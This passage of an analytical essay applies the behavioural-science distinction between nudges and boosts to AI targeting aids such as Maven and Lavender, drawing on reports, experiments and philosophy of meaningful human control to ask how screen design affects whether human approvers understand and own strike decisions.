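# Boosts and nudges in AI targeting aids: building the approver's competence instead of steering the choice

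## How targeting aids present a decision to the person who approves it

A targeting aid is software that finds, ranks or describes possible targets for a human who decides whether to attack. The policy literature classes it as an AI-enabled decision support system, a category that also includes tools for supply planning and wargaming. Each possible target the aid puts forward is a nomination, and the commander or officer who accepts it, rejects it or returns it for more work is the approver. Autonomous weapons are a separate category because they select and attack targets without further human action. Blanchard and Bruun (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, a study for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, explain that this difference matters because a false identification inside an autonomous weapon can lead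 straight to an attack, whereas a false nomination does harm only when a human accepts it and acts on it.

Much therefore depends on the approver, who sees the nomination on a screen that other people designed. Behavioural scientists propose two broad ways to help people make choices. A nudge arranges the presentation so that people tend to choose well, while a boost improves people's competence to make their own choices. Researchers developed both ideas around matters like pensions, diets and medical tests, which are very different from air strikes.

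### One nomination, from sensor to screen

The Maven Smart System, the US military's main AI software platform, has the fullest public record of any targeting aid. Much of the detail is in *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. The explainer draws on Pentagon demonstrations, Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven* and unpublished documents from Palantir, which builds the platform, so parts of it are a vendor's description of its own product.

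Suppose a drone films a vehicle at the edge of a town. The video enters Maven alongside many other feeds (US Central Command, which runs operations in the Middle East, drew on 179 data sources in 2024). A computer-vision model detects the vehicle and puts a yellow box around it on the user's map or video. Human analysts remain responsible for checking such labels, and the platform lets them do this quickly. To pursue the vehicle, a user moves the detection into a targeting workflow. The Pentagon's chief AI officer demonstrated this step as "left click, right click, left click", according to the transcript in Truthdig's *Palantir's 'Workflow' of AI-Directed Death*, a hostile opinion piece.

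The software next shows which aircraft or other weapons could reach the vehicle, and the user compares them by time to strike, distance and fuel. An algorithm can propose and rank the options. The user picks one, orders the strike and watches the result, all in the same interface. The same official, quoted by CSIS, said this work used to involve eight or nine systems, and people moved detections from one to the next by hand.

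The content of the screen has changed from a description (there is a vehicle here) to a proposal to hit this vehicle with that weapon. In an example from *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions*, by the International Committee of the Red Cross, a system that once classified a vehicle as an armoured fighting vehicle later reports 85 percent confidence that it is an enemy tank and recommends long-range artillery. After the approval, software may take over again. Rozouvan writes in *Palantir streamlining software and personnel role towards automated targeting*, a report for the defence publisher Janes, that a military can automate parts of Palantir's platform to the point where a human approves the target and the system connects sensor to weapon. In trials, a soldier gave the approval on a phone or tablet.

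The gains in output are large. In *Building the Tech Coalition*, Probasco (2024) studied the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps. In exercises, the corps used Maven and about 20 people to match a targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000 people in the Iraq war. CSIS credits Maven with helping the United States strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the 2026 war with Iran. Neither figure measures how many of the target nominations were right. CSIS also claims that Maven speeds up decisions "without sacrificing analytical rigor or judgment quality", but it gives no error rate.

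### What the approver has to judge

Admiral Brad Cooper, who leads Central Command, has promised that "Humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot", in a statement reproduced by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. In outline, international humanitarian law, which governs conduct in war, requires the person approving the strike on the vehicle to settle four things.

The approver first has to judge whether the label on the object in the yellow box is correct, and whether it will still be correct at the time of the attack. The approver then has to judge whether the object is a lawful target, which a correct label does not settle, because a correctly identified truck may carry shells or flour. The Israeli army's rules, as summarised in *The IDF's Use of Data Technologies in Intelligence Processing* (IDF, 2024), follow the usual legal test. An object is a lawful target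 if its nature, location, purpose or use makes an effective contribution to military action. A person is one if they belong to an organised armed group or are taking a direct part in hostilities.

The approver must also judge whether the expected incidental harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage that the attacker anticipates. Software can estimate how many people are near the vehicle, but it cannot determine from sensor data how many deaths destroying the vehicle is worth, because that is a value judgement. Finally, the approver must take all feasible precautions, which might mean using a smaller weapon, getting a second source of information, or waiting until the street empties.

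According to the ICRC, humans must make these determinations, and technical indicators can never replace them. Relying on a single output to decide that an object is a lawful target would probably breach the duty to assess information from all available sources. The ICRC also takes up a concern raised by Arthur Holland Michel, who wrote the report it commissioned. When one system merges many analytical steps into a single output, the approver may have to decide only whether to trust the system. The approver must still make all four legal judgements, but the screen may not prompt any of them.

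### Lavender and the twenty seconds

Lavender is an Israeli system that nominates people as targets. *Israel Built An 'AI Factory' For War. It Unleashed It In Gaza* (Dwoskin, 2024), a Washington Post investigation reprinted by the NZ Herald, describes it as a program from 2020 that scores how likely each person is to belong to Hamas or Islamic Jihad. Sharing a WhatsApp group with a known militant, frequently changing address and phone number, or appearing in Hamas files can raise the score.

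The IDF disputes this description of Lavender, saying it is a database that cross-references existing intelligence and that an entry in it is never enough to make someone a target. The IDF says a trained analyst identifies the target, an authorised intelligence officer approves the identification, and an operational commander decides on the strike after legal and other advice, with a separate assessment of civilian harm each time.

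Six Israeli intelligence officers spoke to Abraham (2024) for *Lavender*, an investigation for the Israeli-Palestinian outlet +972 Magazine and its partner Local Call. They said that in the first weeks of the war in Gaza the system had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants, and that officers had sweeping permission to adopt its lists without examining the underlying intelligence. One source reported spending about "20 seconds" on each target before authorising a bombing, just long enough to check that the person was male. This happened even though the army knew of what it regarded as errors in roughly 10 percent of cases. Abraham's opening summary attributes the 20 seconds to a single source, but a follow-up in +972 Magazine attributes it to more than one officer.

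Dwoskin instead reports that analysts took between three minutes and five hours to vet nominations from Lavender and from the Gospel, a companion system that finds buildings and other sites. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) cite her article when they call the account of decisions within seconds "likely incorrect". In their view, the use of Lavender reflected the level of confidence that Israeli commanders were willing to accept under their rules of engagement.

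That goes further than the article does. Dwoskin's sources also say the army had required two pieces of human-derived intelligence to back a Lavender prediction and cut this to one at the start of the war. Some poorly trained soldiers attacked people with no corroboration, and at certain times the only check was that the target was male. "They sometimes cut all the work," one source said. The two figures may also be for different steps. An analyst took three minutes to five hours to vet a nomination, and one officer took 20 seconds to authorise an attack. A single nomination could have gone through both steps. The 20 seconds is credible as testimony about some approvals early in the war, but nobody has shown that it was the norm.

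### How a screen can steer

The layout of the screen will affect how the approver spends the available time, however long that is. The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein supplied the terms for this general effect in *Nudge* (2008). They define a choice architect as someone responsible for "organizing the context in which people make decisions". Choice architecture is that context, including the order of the options, the defaults, the wording and the effort each option takes. In their stock example, the arrangement of dishes in a school cafeteria affects what children eat. A nudge is any aspect of the choice architecture that "alters people's behavior in a predictable way without ..." or significantly changing their economic incentives, and it must be easy and cheap to avoid. They also argue that no arrangement is neutral, since the dishes have to be placed somewhere,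 and the same applies to nominations on a targeting screen.

An aid that prioritises targets influences which of them the user sees and focuses on, as Blanchard and Bruun point out. An approver with 200 nominations and time to study only 30 will study the top 30, so the sorting rule determines which cases a person examines. If the highest scores come first, the doubtful cases at the bottom get the least attention. A designer could instead list the nominations with the lowest confidence scores first.

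A preselected answer would be a stronger influence. CSIS does not describe Maven as preselecting "approve", and in both the American and the Israeli accounts a person must act before a strike. Something close to a default can still arise. A user can accept the top entry in a ranked list of weapons without composing an alternative. And if officers may adopt a whole list without examining the reasons for it, as Abraham's sources describe, the list is in effect accepted unless someone objects.

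Colour is the third, and designers like to use green, yellow or red to show a confidence score. In the nearest documented case, colour showed a different number, the share of residents still present in an area. In Dwoskin's account, soldiers used software that divided the number of people in a district, inferred from phones connecting to a nearby cell tower, by the number who normally lived there. A building with an occupancy of 25 percent or less showed green and could go to a commander for a decision on bombing. The soldier who described this was stunned by how crude it was, because it missed phones that were switched off and children who had none. In an invented district of 1,000 residents where 400 remain, half of them without a working phone, the software would count 200, compute 20 percent and show green, although the true figure is 40 percent. Green also looks the same at 2 percent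 as at 25. Human Rights Watch's *Questions and Answers* (2024) likewise concluded that four digital tools Israel used in Gaza relied on faulty data and inexact approximations.

The last feature is the effort needed to reject a recommendation. A user can move a Maven detection towards a strike in three clicks. CSIS describes that path in some detail but says little about how a user rejects a detection. In the Israeli case, questioning a recommendation took more effort at higher ranks. An individual analyst could double-click to see the basis for a prediction, but senior commanders did not learn whether a recommendation came from an algorithm or from human sources, according to officials who spoke to Dwoskin. A commander who wanted to refuse because the evidence was only a score would first have had to find that out. If refusing takes a written justification and a second signature while approving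 takes a tap, the screen no longer meets Thaler and Sunstein's condition that a nudge be easy to avoid.

The way a targeting aid presents a decision could push trained officers into either of two opposite errors, though how much it does so is an empirical question. Automation bias is following wrong machine advice out of too much trust in it, and algorithm aversion is rejecting correct advice out of too little. Kahn and colleagues illustrate algorithm aversion with the USS Vincennes, the American cruiser that shot down Iran Air Flight 655 in 1988. By their account, the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, overrode it.

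Legal and ethical writing on targeting focuses mostly on automation bias. Shereshevsky (2026), in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, objects that this literature tends to assume the bias without testing for it. In an experiment he ran with Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross, participants were more willing to approve a strike when relying on human intelligence officers than when relying on a decision support system. The gap disappeared once participants received more detailed information. He cautions that this is one study with clear limitations. Even so, it casts doubt on the assumption that the designer's only task is to slow approvers down.

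A design change that reduces one kind of error can increase the other. Extra steps before approval will stop some bad strikes, but also some good ones, perhaps including attacks on people who are about to kill civilians. A more selective nudge could add steps only where the aid's data look sparse, but it would work only as well as the aid can detect its own weaknesses. Instead of steering the approver, the designer could try to improve the approver's judgment. An approver who understood what the score meant and where it tends to fail could catch mistakes the designer never anticipated. That understanding takes training to acquire and time to use, and approvers may have little of either.

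## What separates a boost from a nudge

Teaching an approver what a confidence score means, and where it tends to fail, is a boost. The standard definition comes from Hertwig and Grüne-Yanoff (2017), who describe boosts as interventions that "target competences rather than immediate behavior". The competence can be narrow, like keeping a small shop's accounts, or general, like reasoning with statistics. A boost may train the person, for instance in a new decision rule, or change the surroundings, for instance by showing the same risk in a form that is easier to reason with. The people it is meant for must be able to see its aim and be free to decline it.

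An army can order its officers onto a course, which limits their freedom to decline a boost. Hertwig and Grüne-Yanoff (2019), in *Nudging and Boosting Financial Decisions*, admit that boosts in a compulsory school curriculum would curtail pupils' autonomy, and the same must hold for compulsory military training. But an officer who has taken the course still chooses whether to use the skill when a target nomination appears.

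### Seven differences

Hertwig and Grüne-Yanoff compare nudges with boosts on seven dimensions. They keep the contrast sharp by comparing nudges that teach nothing, such as defaults, with long-term boosts, which give people a lasting skill.

| Dimension | Nudge that teaches nothing | Long-term boost |
|---|---|---|
| Intervention target | Behaviour | Competence |
| Research roots | Studies of people's systematic errors | Studies of what people do well within their limits |
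| Causal pathway | Uses a weakness such as inertia by changing the surroundings | Adds skills, knowledge or tools, or makes the surroundings easier to reason with |
| View of the mind | A fast automatic system and a slow, effortful one | Mental processes that people can develop |
| Reversibility | Behaviour goes back when the nudge goes | Effects persist when the boost ends |
| Ambition | Repair of a serious mistake in one setting | Skills for a whole domain, or for several |
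| Ethical implications | May infringe autonomy and transparency | Necessarily open, and people can refuse it |

A nudge targets the choice and a boost targets the approver's competence, so success means something different for each. Suppose designers find that officers approve too many nominations of vehicles that a drone has filmed from only one angle. As a nudge, the designers could put those nominations on a separate page that takes an extra click to open, and the nudge would succeed if approvals fell. As a boost, they could teach officers why a single angle produces false labels. The boost would succeed if officers got better at picking out the false labels, whether approvals fell or rose.

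Hertwig and Grüne-Yanoff use pensions to illustrate how the causal pathways of nudges and boosts differ. In Save More Tomorrow, a scheme by Thaler and the economist Shlomo Benartzi, employees commit now to paying part of their future pay rises into a pension. The scheme relies on two weaknesses. People mind a future sacrifice less than an immediate one, and they rarely bother to leave a scheme once enrolled. Employees do not have to learn anything about saving. A savings boost would instead teach simple rules, such as splitting money equally among the available funds, and use exercises that help people feel connected to their older selves.

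That boost is hypothetical, but there is evidence for teaching rules of thumb. Drexler, Fischer and Schoar (2014) taught owners of very small businesses in the Dominican Republic to keep business and household money in separate drawers and move money between them only with a written IOU. These owners improved their financial practices more than owners who took a standard accounting course.

Grüne-Yanoff, Marchionni and Feufel (2018), in *Toward a Framework for Selecting Behavioural Policies*, turn the two pathways into simple models. Let R be the repertoire of rules of thumb that a person has available, E the environment in which the person decides, and B the resulting behaviour. The function h represents how a rule of thumb leads to behaviour. In the nudge model,

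B = h(E).

A given type of environment always triggers the same rule, so a designer who wants different behaviour has to change E. In the boost model,

B = h(R, E).

A boost relies on the person to read cues in the environment and select a suitable rule, so a trainer can change behaviour by teaching the person more rules without changing the environment.

An officer who always takes the top entry in a list of weapons fits the nudge model, and the designer can help by reordering the list. An officer who has learned to check the age of the last image before trusting a label fits the boost model. Both models also include the environment, E, so training cannot fully make up for a bad screen. If the screen does not show the age of the image, the officer cannot apply the new rule. Grüne-Yanoff and his co-authors do not claim that either model is true in general, and they allow that each may hold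 for different rules of thumb.

Boosts and nudges differ less clearly in transparency. A nudge can work without anyone noticing it, whereas a boost needs people's attention and cooperation. Many nudges are public, though, as Hertwig and Grüne-Yanoff grant of automatic pension enrolment. They reply that people can see a default without seeing how it changes their behaviour. Similarly, an approver may know that the software sorts nominations by score without realising how much the order affects which ones they examine carefully. Whether the greater openness of boosts makes the decision more fully the approver's own is a separate dispute.

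### Two accounts of human error

The two camps first disagreed about why people make mistakes. In the 1970s the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman started the heuristics-and-biases programme. They argued that people rely on heuristics, or mental shortcuts, which usually work but also lead to predictable errors. One such error is neglect of the base rate. An approver using a targeting aid would make this error by forgetting how few of the things the system examined are true targets.

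Researchers in this tradition often compare such errors to optical illusions. Two lines can still look unequal to someone who has just measured them and found them equal. Kahneman later attributed the errors to a fast, automatic "System 1", which he described as "not readily educable". If he is right, an army that trains its approvers to resist these errors is largely wasting its time and should redesign the screen instead.

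The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer and his colleagues, including Hertwig, drew a different conclusion. They use the term ecological rationality for the fit between a rule of thumb and the environment in which someone uses it. A rule that ignores most of the information can match or beat a complex method when knowledge is incomplete. For example, people asked which of two cities is larger do well to pick the one they have heard of, as long as large cities tend to be better known. Pachur and Hertwig (2006) found that people frequently didn't use this rule when recognition was a poor guide to the right answer. On this account, many errors come from a bad match between rule and environment, and a better display or rule can correct them.

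Critics of the heuristics-and-biases experiments also thought that the set-up made people look worse than they are. In studies from the 1950s and 1960s, people often had repeated practice and feedback, and reviewers concluded that they were fairly good intuitive statisticians. According to *Boosting* (Herzog and Hertwig, 2025), the heuristics-and-biases experiments, which came later, mostly used written scenarios that gave people little chance to learn. This supports the case for boosts, but it may not help approvers much. An officer who rejects a nomination may never find out whether the vehicle was a tank, and one who approves it can't always tell from the wreckage. Approvers could therefore be more like the participants who were given written scenarios than those who practised with feedback.

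Supporters of boosting need only believe that people's mental processes can improve and are worth improving, even if Gigerenzer's programme is wrong about some things. They can also draw on other research, such as Gary Klein's studies of fire commanders, who often act well under time pressure by matching a scene to patterns they have learned, without comparing options. Some people also doubt that nudges are the more dependable tool. Herzog and Hertwig cite a 2022 meta-analysis by Maier and colleagues, who, after correcting for journals' tendency to publish positive results, found no evidence that nudges work. Herzog and Hertwig, who advocate boosting, add that the evidence for defaults is robust.

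### Kinds of boost

A short-term boost improves a judgment only in the situation where someone supplies it. In studies that Hertwig and Grüne-Yanoff describe, doctors, lawyers, patients and students reasoned better, without any instruction, when researchers restated probabilities as natural frequencies, or counts of cases. The researchers did not try to improve their reasoning beyond those problems. A long-term boost enables people to do the conversion themselves. Sedlmeier and Gigerenzer (2001) taught this skill with a computer tutorial and found no drop in performance after 15 weeks. For an approver, the short-term boost would be a screen that clearly displays the aid's error record, and the long-term boost would be a course that teaches officers to ask for that record when it is missing.

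Hertwig and Grüne-Yanoff also sort long-term boosts by the competence they improve. Risk literacy boosts help people understand statistics, so they are useful only where someone has collected the figures. Where there are no such figures, uncertainty management boosts provide simple procedures, like a short sequence of yes-or-no checks or a rule for combining several people's judgments. Motivational boosts help people manage their own attention and self-control. One method is to make an if-then plan. For example, an officer might decide that after approving ten nominations in a row, they will check the next one against the original footage.

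Herzog and Hertwig's more recent review adds competences for the digital world. Their example is lateral reading, a habit of professional fact-checkers, who leave a doubtful web page and search for what others say about its source instead of studying the page more closely. An approver could similarly leave the nomination and look for a record of the same vehicle from a different sensor.

### When a nudge educates

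Sunstein was not persuaded that boosts are a separate category. In a 2016 reply to an earlier paper by Grüne-Yanoff and Hertwig, he wrote that "some of the best nudges are boosts". He meant what he calls educative nudges, such as warnings, reminders, nutrition labels and statistics in a form people can understand. These are meant to help people deliberate, so they do not rely on inertia.

Hertwig and Grüne-Yanoff concede much of this. They agree that educative nudges and short-term boosts "largely overlap", since both are local fixes and both need some motivation and skill from the person. But they still see a difference in ambition. A clear label helps people only where it appears, and commercial firms and others will go on designing choices to suit themselves. People who have learned to interpret risks can cope even where no well-meaning designer has helped them. An approver's situation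 is similar, because the software may change with the next update, a coalition partner may use a different aid, and the enemy will try to fool both aids.

Herzog and Hertwig also offer a checklist for choosing between the two approaches. They consider nudging questionable if any one of these conditions holds: people's goals are uncertain, varied or in conflict; the nudge has to be invisible to work; the designer may not be benevolent; private firms can create harmful choice architectures; or the aim is a lasting, general change in behaviour. By that standard, nudging is questionable on almost any targeting screen, if only because commanders want both speed and few civilian deaths, which can conflict. The standard seems too strict to be of much use, since the nominations have to appear in some order, and any order may influence the approver. Boosting, in turn, requires people to have the ability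 and motivation to learn.

### Removing the intervention

Because the definitions overlap in practice, Hertwig and Grüne-Yanoff propose testing what happens when an effective intervention is removed and everything else stays the same. If behaviour returns to what it was before, the intervention was probably a nudge, and if the new behaviour persists, it was more likely a boost.

Hertwig and Grüne-Yanoff, who devised the test, acknowledge an exception. A nudge that people meet every day can leave a habit behind. Suppose a screen imposes a ten-second pause before every approval, and the designers remove it a year later. Officers who keep pausing would pass the test, and Hertwig and Grüne-Yanoff say that in such cases the nudge has become a boost. That classification is generous, because the officers have a new habit but may be no better at spotting a false label than they were a year earlier.

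Short-term boosts cause the opposite problem. If a clear display of the aid's error record improves decisions only while it is on the screen, the test would classify the display as a nudge. Herzog and Hertwig's updated table avoids this by listing persistence only for long-term boosts. The test therefore cannot separate short-term boosts from nudges, and many useful screen features would be short-term boosts.

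A better test for a targeting aid would measure whether officers can tell valid nominations from invalid ones, as well as whether the feature's effect lasts without it. Researchers would remove the feature, then give officers a new mix of valid and invalid nominations. Officers who had only picked up a habit of rejecting would reject more of both, while those who had gained a competence would reject more of the invalid ones but no more of the valid ones.

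### A nudge and a boost on hospital wards

Few researchers have compared a nudge with a boost on professionals at work. *Improving hand hygiene in hospitals* (van Roekel, Reinhard and Grimmelikhuijsen, 2021) reports one such comparison, carried out in spring 2019 in a regional hospital in the Netherlands. In interviews, nurses described the hand hygiene protocol as long and burdensome, and some wondered how much strict compliance mattered.

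The researchers chose three similar wards and randomly assigned each to a nudge, a boost or no intervention. On the nudge ward, which treated stomach, bowel and liver patients, posters and flyers with the slogan "in good hands" presented hand cleaning as an act of care for the patient. On the boost ward, a day-treatment unit, they gave facts about risk, including that one in twenty patients gets an infection in hospital. An orthopaedic ward received no intervention.

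An observer followed nurses during busy hours and recorded whether they cleaned their hands each time the protocol required it, for a total of 348 occasions. Two rounds of observation came before the posters went up and one soon afterwards. The last round was a week later, when the posters had gone. The coefficients of the researchers' statistical model give these compliance rates:

| Ward | First round before | Second round before | With posters | After removal |
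|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nudge | 52% | 53% | 89% | 75% |
| Boost | 48% | 56% | 77% | 80% |
| No intervention | 57% | 44% | 55% | 61% |

Compliance on the nudge ward rose by 35.8 percentage points and then fell by 13.9. On the boost ward it rose by 21.4 points and then by another 2.6. One sentence in the paper swaps the two initial gains, but its coefficients and conclusion agree with the figures here. *Building the Behavior Change Toolkit*, the researchers' summary in Behavioral Scientist, likewise reports 77 and then 80 percent for the boost ward. These results roughly match the theory, which predicts a larger immediate effect from the nudge and a steadier one from the boost.

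The evidence that the boost lasted longer is weak, however. A week after the posters came down, the nudge ward was still 22 points above its rate just before they went up, so most of the nudge's effect also remained. Compliance on the ward with no posters rose 17 points over the same period. The boost looks much better when the first round is the baseline, with a gain of 32 points against 23 for the nudge and 4 for the untreated ward. In the model that covers all three wards, neither intervention had a statistically significant effect in the last round. Van Roekel and colleagues rightly call their finding on persistence tentative, since the study had one ward per condition and an observer who could see the posters.

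Whether the boost ward received a boost is also debatable. The researchers acknowledge that the difference between their interventions was somewhat tenuous, and they did not measure whether nurses understood infection risk better afterward. One fact on the poster was that MRSA infections had halved in two American hospitals after staff improved their hygiene. This is a relative figure, a format Hertwig and Grüne-Yanoff list as misleading. At most, the poster was a short-term boost, which is hard to distinguish from an educative nudge.

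The study shows that a simple message can change what busy professionals do. The nurses should have cleaned their hands on every occasion the observer counted, so cleaning them more often was always an improvement. An approver, however, has to accept some nominations and reject others. If a poster made officers approve fewer nominations, someone would have to check which ones they rejected before counting it as a success.

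### Five features of a targeting screen

To classify a screen feature as a boost or a nudge, it helps to ask whether it works through the approver's understanding, whether it can work without the approver noticing it, and what effect remains after it is removed.

A ranked list is a nudge because it works even if the approver never thinks about the order, and its effect disappears if the designer shuffles the list. This is also true of a sensible order, such as one that puts the doubtful cases first. A very long list may not count as a nudge, because an approver who cannot reach the end cannot easily avoid the effect of the sorting rule.

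A confidence score is harder to classify. If the approver understands what a figure of 85 percent means, Sunstein could call it an educative nudge and Hertwig could call it a short-term boost. But many approvers will not know what the 85 percent is a percentage of. Psychologists have found that people who do not weigh an argument closely rely on surface cues, such as the expertise of its source. An unexplained score probably works as such a cue, which makes a high score a nudge towards approval. Explaining what the score measures and how often the aid has been right at that level would bring it closer to a boost.

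The clearest short-term boost of the five is a count of past errors. For example, the screen might show that 30 of the last 200 vehicles the aid labelled as tanks in this terrain turned out to be something else. The figure is useful only if the approver reads and interprets it, and they can then consider whether the vehicle on the screen resembles those 30. If the count is removed, most of the benefit is lost unless the approver has learned what the aid tends to get wrong. Showing the number 30 in large red type, without the 200, would be a nudge towards rejection.

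Requiring officers to write a reason does not in itself teach them anything. An officer who cannot tell a good label from a bad one will write a bad reason, so the requirement is not a boost, though it may encourage officers to use competence they already have. If nobody can proceed without writing something, the requirement is a rule rather than strictly a nudge, but it still steers officers towards approval if it applies only to rejections.

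An optional prompt asking approvers for a reason, whichever way they decide, would be closer to what Herzog and Hertwig call "nudge plus", a nudge combined with a moment of reflection. They report an experiment in which Banerjee and colleagues (2023) asked people whether they would pledge to eat more sustainably, then showed them a food delivery menu with the greenest order already selected. Of the interventions tested, this combination increased people's intention to choose sustainable food the most. However, the orders were hypothetical, and the researchers wanted to steer everyone in the same direction, which is not the aim with approvers.

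Finally, approvers might set up the layout themselves. Reijula and Hertwig (2022) call this self-nudging, and Herzog and Hertwig count it as a boost because people learn how choice architecture affects them and use that knowledge for their own ends. Their example is the app one sec, which makes users wait a few seconds before opening social media or other apps they have chosen. After six weeks, users opened those apps 57 percent less. An approver could hide the confidence score until after a first look at the footage, or add a pause before each approval. Each setting stops working when the approver switches it off, but the approver can still use what they learned to arrange the next screen.

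The approver's aims may not matter most. Herzog and Hertwig favour self-nudging partly because the person who designs the nudge also bears its consequences. In targeting, other people bear those consequences and may be killed. A tired officer might self-nudge by arranging the screen to clear the queue as fast as possible.

In *The ethics of boost*, a reply to *Moving from nudging to boosting* (Hertwig, Michie and colleagues, 2025), the philosopher Luc Bovens (2025) raises a different difficulty. If people can increase their capacities by nudging themselves, Bovens argues, they can also do so by authorizing someone else to nudge them, as when a person who wants to eat better lets a spouse plan the meals. By that reasoning, a ranked list with the doubtful cases first would be a boost if the officers had asked the designer for it and a nudge if the vendor had imposed it, even though the two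 screens would look the same.

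## Whether boosts keep the approver the author of the decision

An approver is the author of a decision when it rests on reasons that the approver has understood and weighed. Officers might give as much thought to a screen the vendor imposed as to an identical one they asked for, so knowing who asked for the screen tells us little about whether they still author their decisions.

Suppose an officer approves a strike on a truck. Two sensors indicate that it carries a rocket launcher, the latest image is four minutes old, and the nearest house looks empty. The officer is the author of the approval if they know these facts, understand why each one favours the strike, and have weighed them against the chance that a family is still in the house. An officer who only tapped a green box is not its author, even if one click would have shown the same facts. Most approvals probably fall between these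 two cases, so authorship is a matter of degree.

### The final click, the law and the right answer

Giving final approval does not by itself make someone the author of a decision. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, the philosophers Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) wrote mainly about weapons that select targets by themselves, but much of their account also fits a person who approves a machine's proposals. They argue that having a human "in the loop" is not enough for control. Someone who presses a button by reflex whenever a light comes on helps cause what follows, but has too little information and too few options to influence it. Even a person who contributes a good deal may lack control if they cannot understand what the system can actually do.

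A person can also be legally responsible for a decision without being its author. Some forms of liability require little more than causing the harm, so a court could hold someone liable for a decision they barely understood. Criminal responsibility usually requires knowledge and intention as well. The law of war places duties of precaution on "those who plan or decide upon an attack". In the Lieber Institute's *Deciding with AI Systems* (2025), Anna Rosalie Greipl cites this phrase as one of the few places where that law clearly implies a human decision-maker. The duties presumably still apply to an officer who approves a strike without thinking.

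An approver can be the author of a wrong decision. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven imagine a commander who knows that a weapon cannot comply with the laws of war and uses it anyway to gain an advantage. The commander controls the weapon, and the attack is a deliberate crime. An approver can also be right without being the author of the decision. If nine in ten nominations are valid, an officer who approves everything will be right nine times in ten but will not be the author of any of those decisions.

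Authorship doesn't guarantee a lawful or correct decision, but it can help prevent a bad one. An officer who understands why the truck is a target also understands what would make it stop being one, such as a family returning to the house, and can call off the strike. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven make a similar point about human control in general. They want people in the chain who are able and motivated to prevent a bad outcome, as well as someone to blame afterwards.

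### The tracing condition

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven adapt a theory of moral responsibility by the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza. In that theory, people are responsible for an action if the process that led to it could have responded to strong reasons for acting otherwise and was their own. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven turn these two requirements into conditions on a whole system of people and machines. The tracking condition requires the system's behaviour to vary with the relevant moral reasons of human beings and with the facts that bear on those reasons.

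The tracing condition concerns understanding. At least one person involved in designing or using the system must meet two requirements:

- They understand, or are in a position to understand, what the system can do and what effects its use may have.
- They understand, or are in a position to understand, that others may legitimately react to them morally, for example by blaming them, because of those effects and the role they occupy.

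The same person has to know a targeting aid's limits and accept responsibility for the moral decisions. Suppose that programmers know the limits but assume that commanders will take care of the moral decisions. The commanders accept that duty but, for lack of training, overestimate the aid. Nobody meets both requirements, so the system is outside meaningful human control.

Authorship requires more than the tracing condition does. An aid could satisfy that condition because its chief engineer understands it and accepts the blame for its effects, even if no approver is the author of any approval. Someone who is merely in a position to understand also meets the condition, whereas an author must have understood the decision in question.

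Responsibility can also be traced to an earlier moment. A drunk driver may be too impaired to be responsible at the time of the crash, but is responsible for having chosen to drink. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven apply this to pilots, who rely on automatic collision avoidance in split-second emergencies. Pilots should find out before the flight, in person or through others, whether they will be able to do what they ought to do in that cockpit. An approver with 20 seconds per nomination is in a similar position, and has to learn before the shift begins how the aid fails.

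This is partly why the two philosophers call for training. They cite Dan Saxon, a former war crimes prosecutor, who listed six things a general should consider before deploying an autonomous weapon, including whether the enemy could tamper with its software. An official procedure can require commanders to assess all six without making them able to do it.

### The argument in four steps

The case that boosts are better for authorship than nudges can be set out as follows.

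1. An approver is the author of a decision only if it rests on reasons that the approver grasps.
2. Nudges that work through inertia (people's tendency to leave things as they are) or salience (how much something stands out) bypass those reasons.
3. Boosts strengthen the approver's grasp of those reasons.
4. So, other things being equal, boosts preserve authorship better than such nudges do.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give some support to step 2. They list "strong nudging" with subliminal persuasion and brainwashing among the influences that produce behaviour through a process that people have reason not to regard as their own. But they do not say how strong a nudge has to be to count, and a ranked list is a much weaker influence than brainwashing.

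### Rules that other people wrote

An officer can be the author of an approval even when many of the reasons for it come from lawyers and superiors, just as a judge decides a case by applying statutes that other people wrote. Officers do not choose the laws of war, their rules of engagement or the aims of the campaign, but they still have to judge whether a particular truck is a permitted target and whether the expected harm to civilians would be excessive.

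An approver's role limits the reasons they may act on, but an officer who understands why a rule exists and why it covers a particular truck can still be the author of the decision to apply it. If a superior has already ordered the strike and the officer only enters a code, the superior is the author of the decision.

Step 1 could also set too high a standard for authorship. Greipl argues that the law of war assumes an idealised decision-maker who is perfectly rational, free of emotion and bias, and in control of the technology. If authorship required all of this, nobody would ever have been the author of a targeting decision, even one made without software.

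Even requiring people to list their reasons would be too strict. The fire commanders Klein studied may struggle to explain afterwards which pattern they recognised. But a commander who senses that a floor is about to give way and pulls the crew out has surely made that decision. Grasping a reason is therefore better understood as being sensitive to it, as this commander was, who would have left the crew inside if the floor had been sound. If so, a well-written justification is weak evidence of authorship, because people can write one after they have decided.

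### Nudges that point to reasons

Step 2 is too broad. The philosopher Neil Levy defends "nudges to reason", which aim to make people more receptive to evidence. A critic says that these also fail to respect autonomy. Levy replies that the criticism shows at most that they may threaten autonomy when used in certain ways.

Suppose the aid draws a red outline around a school 80 metres from the truck. The outline works through salience, because its colour draws the officer's attention to the school. But the officer then thinks about the children who may be inside, and they are a reason against the strike. A red outline around the truck would give the officer nothing new to weigh, and might only make the truck seem more dangerous. So salience can direct people to reasons as well as bypass them. Even the outline around the school could mislead the officer, if the aid marks schools but not shelters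 and the officer assumes an unmarked building is empty.

The other difficulty is that every list has some order. Because Sunstein regards nudges as inevitable, he thinks it pointless to object to them in general. Koralus (2025), in *The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents*, disagrees. He sees as little use in calling every unplanned influence on a choice "choice architecture" as in calling the streets of old cities that grew without a planner "urban planning". He also thinks framing effects, in which equivalent presentations of a choice lead to different decisions, are rarer than popular books suggest.

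His comparison with old cities does not help much here, since somebody wrote the sorting rule for the nominations. The claim about framing effects is more useful because an army can check it. If researchers shuffle the nominations and officers still approve the same ones, the order does little harm to the officers' authorship of the decision, even though some order may be unavoidable.

### Lessons that someone else chose

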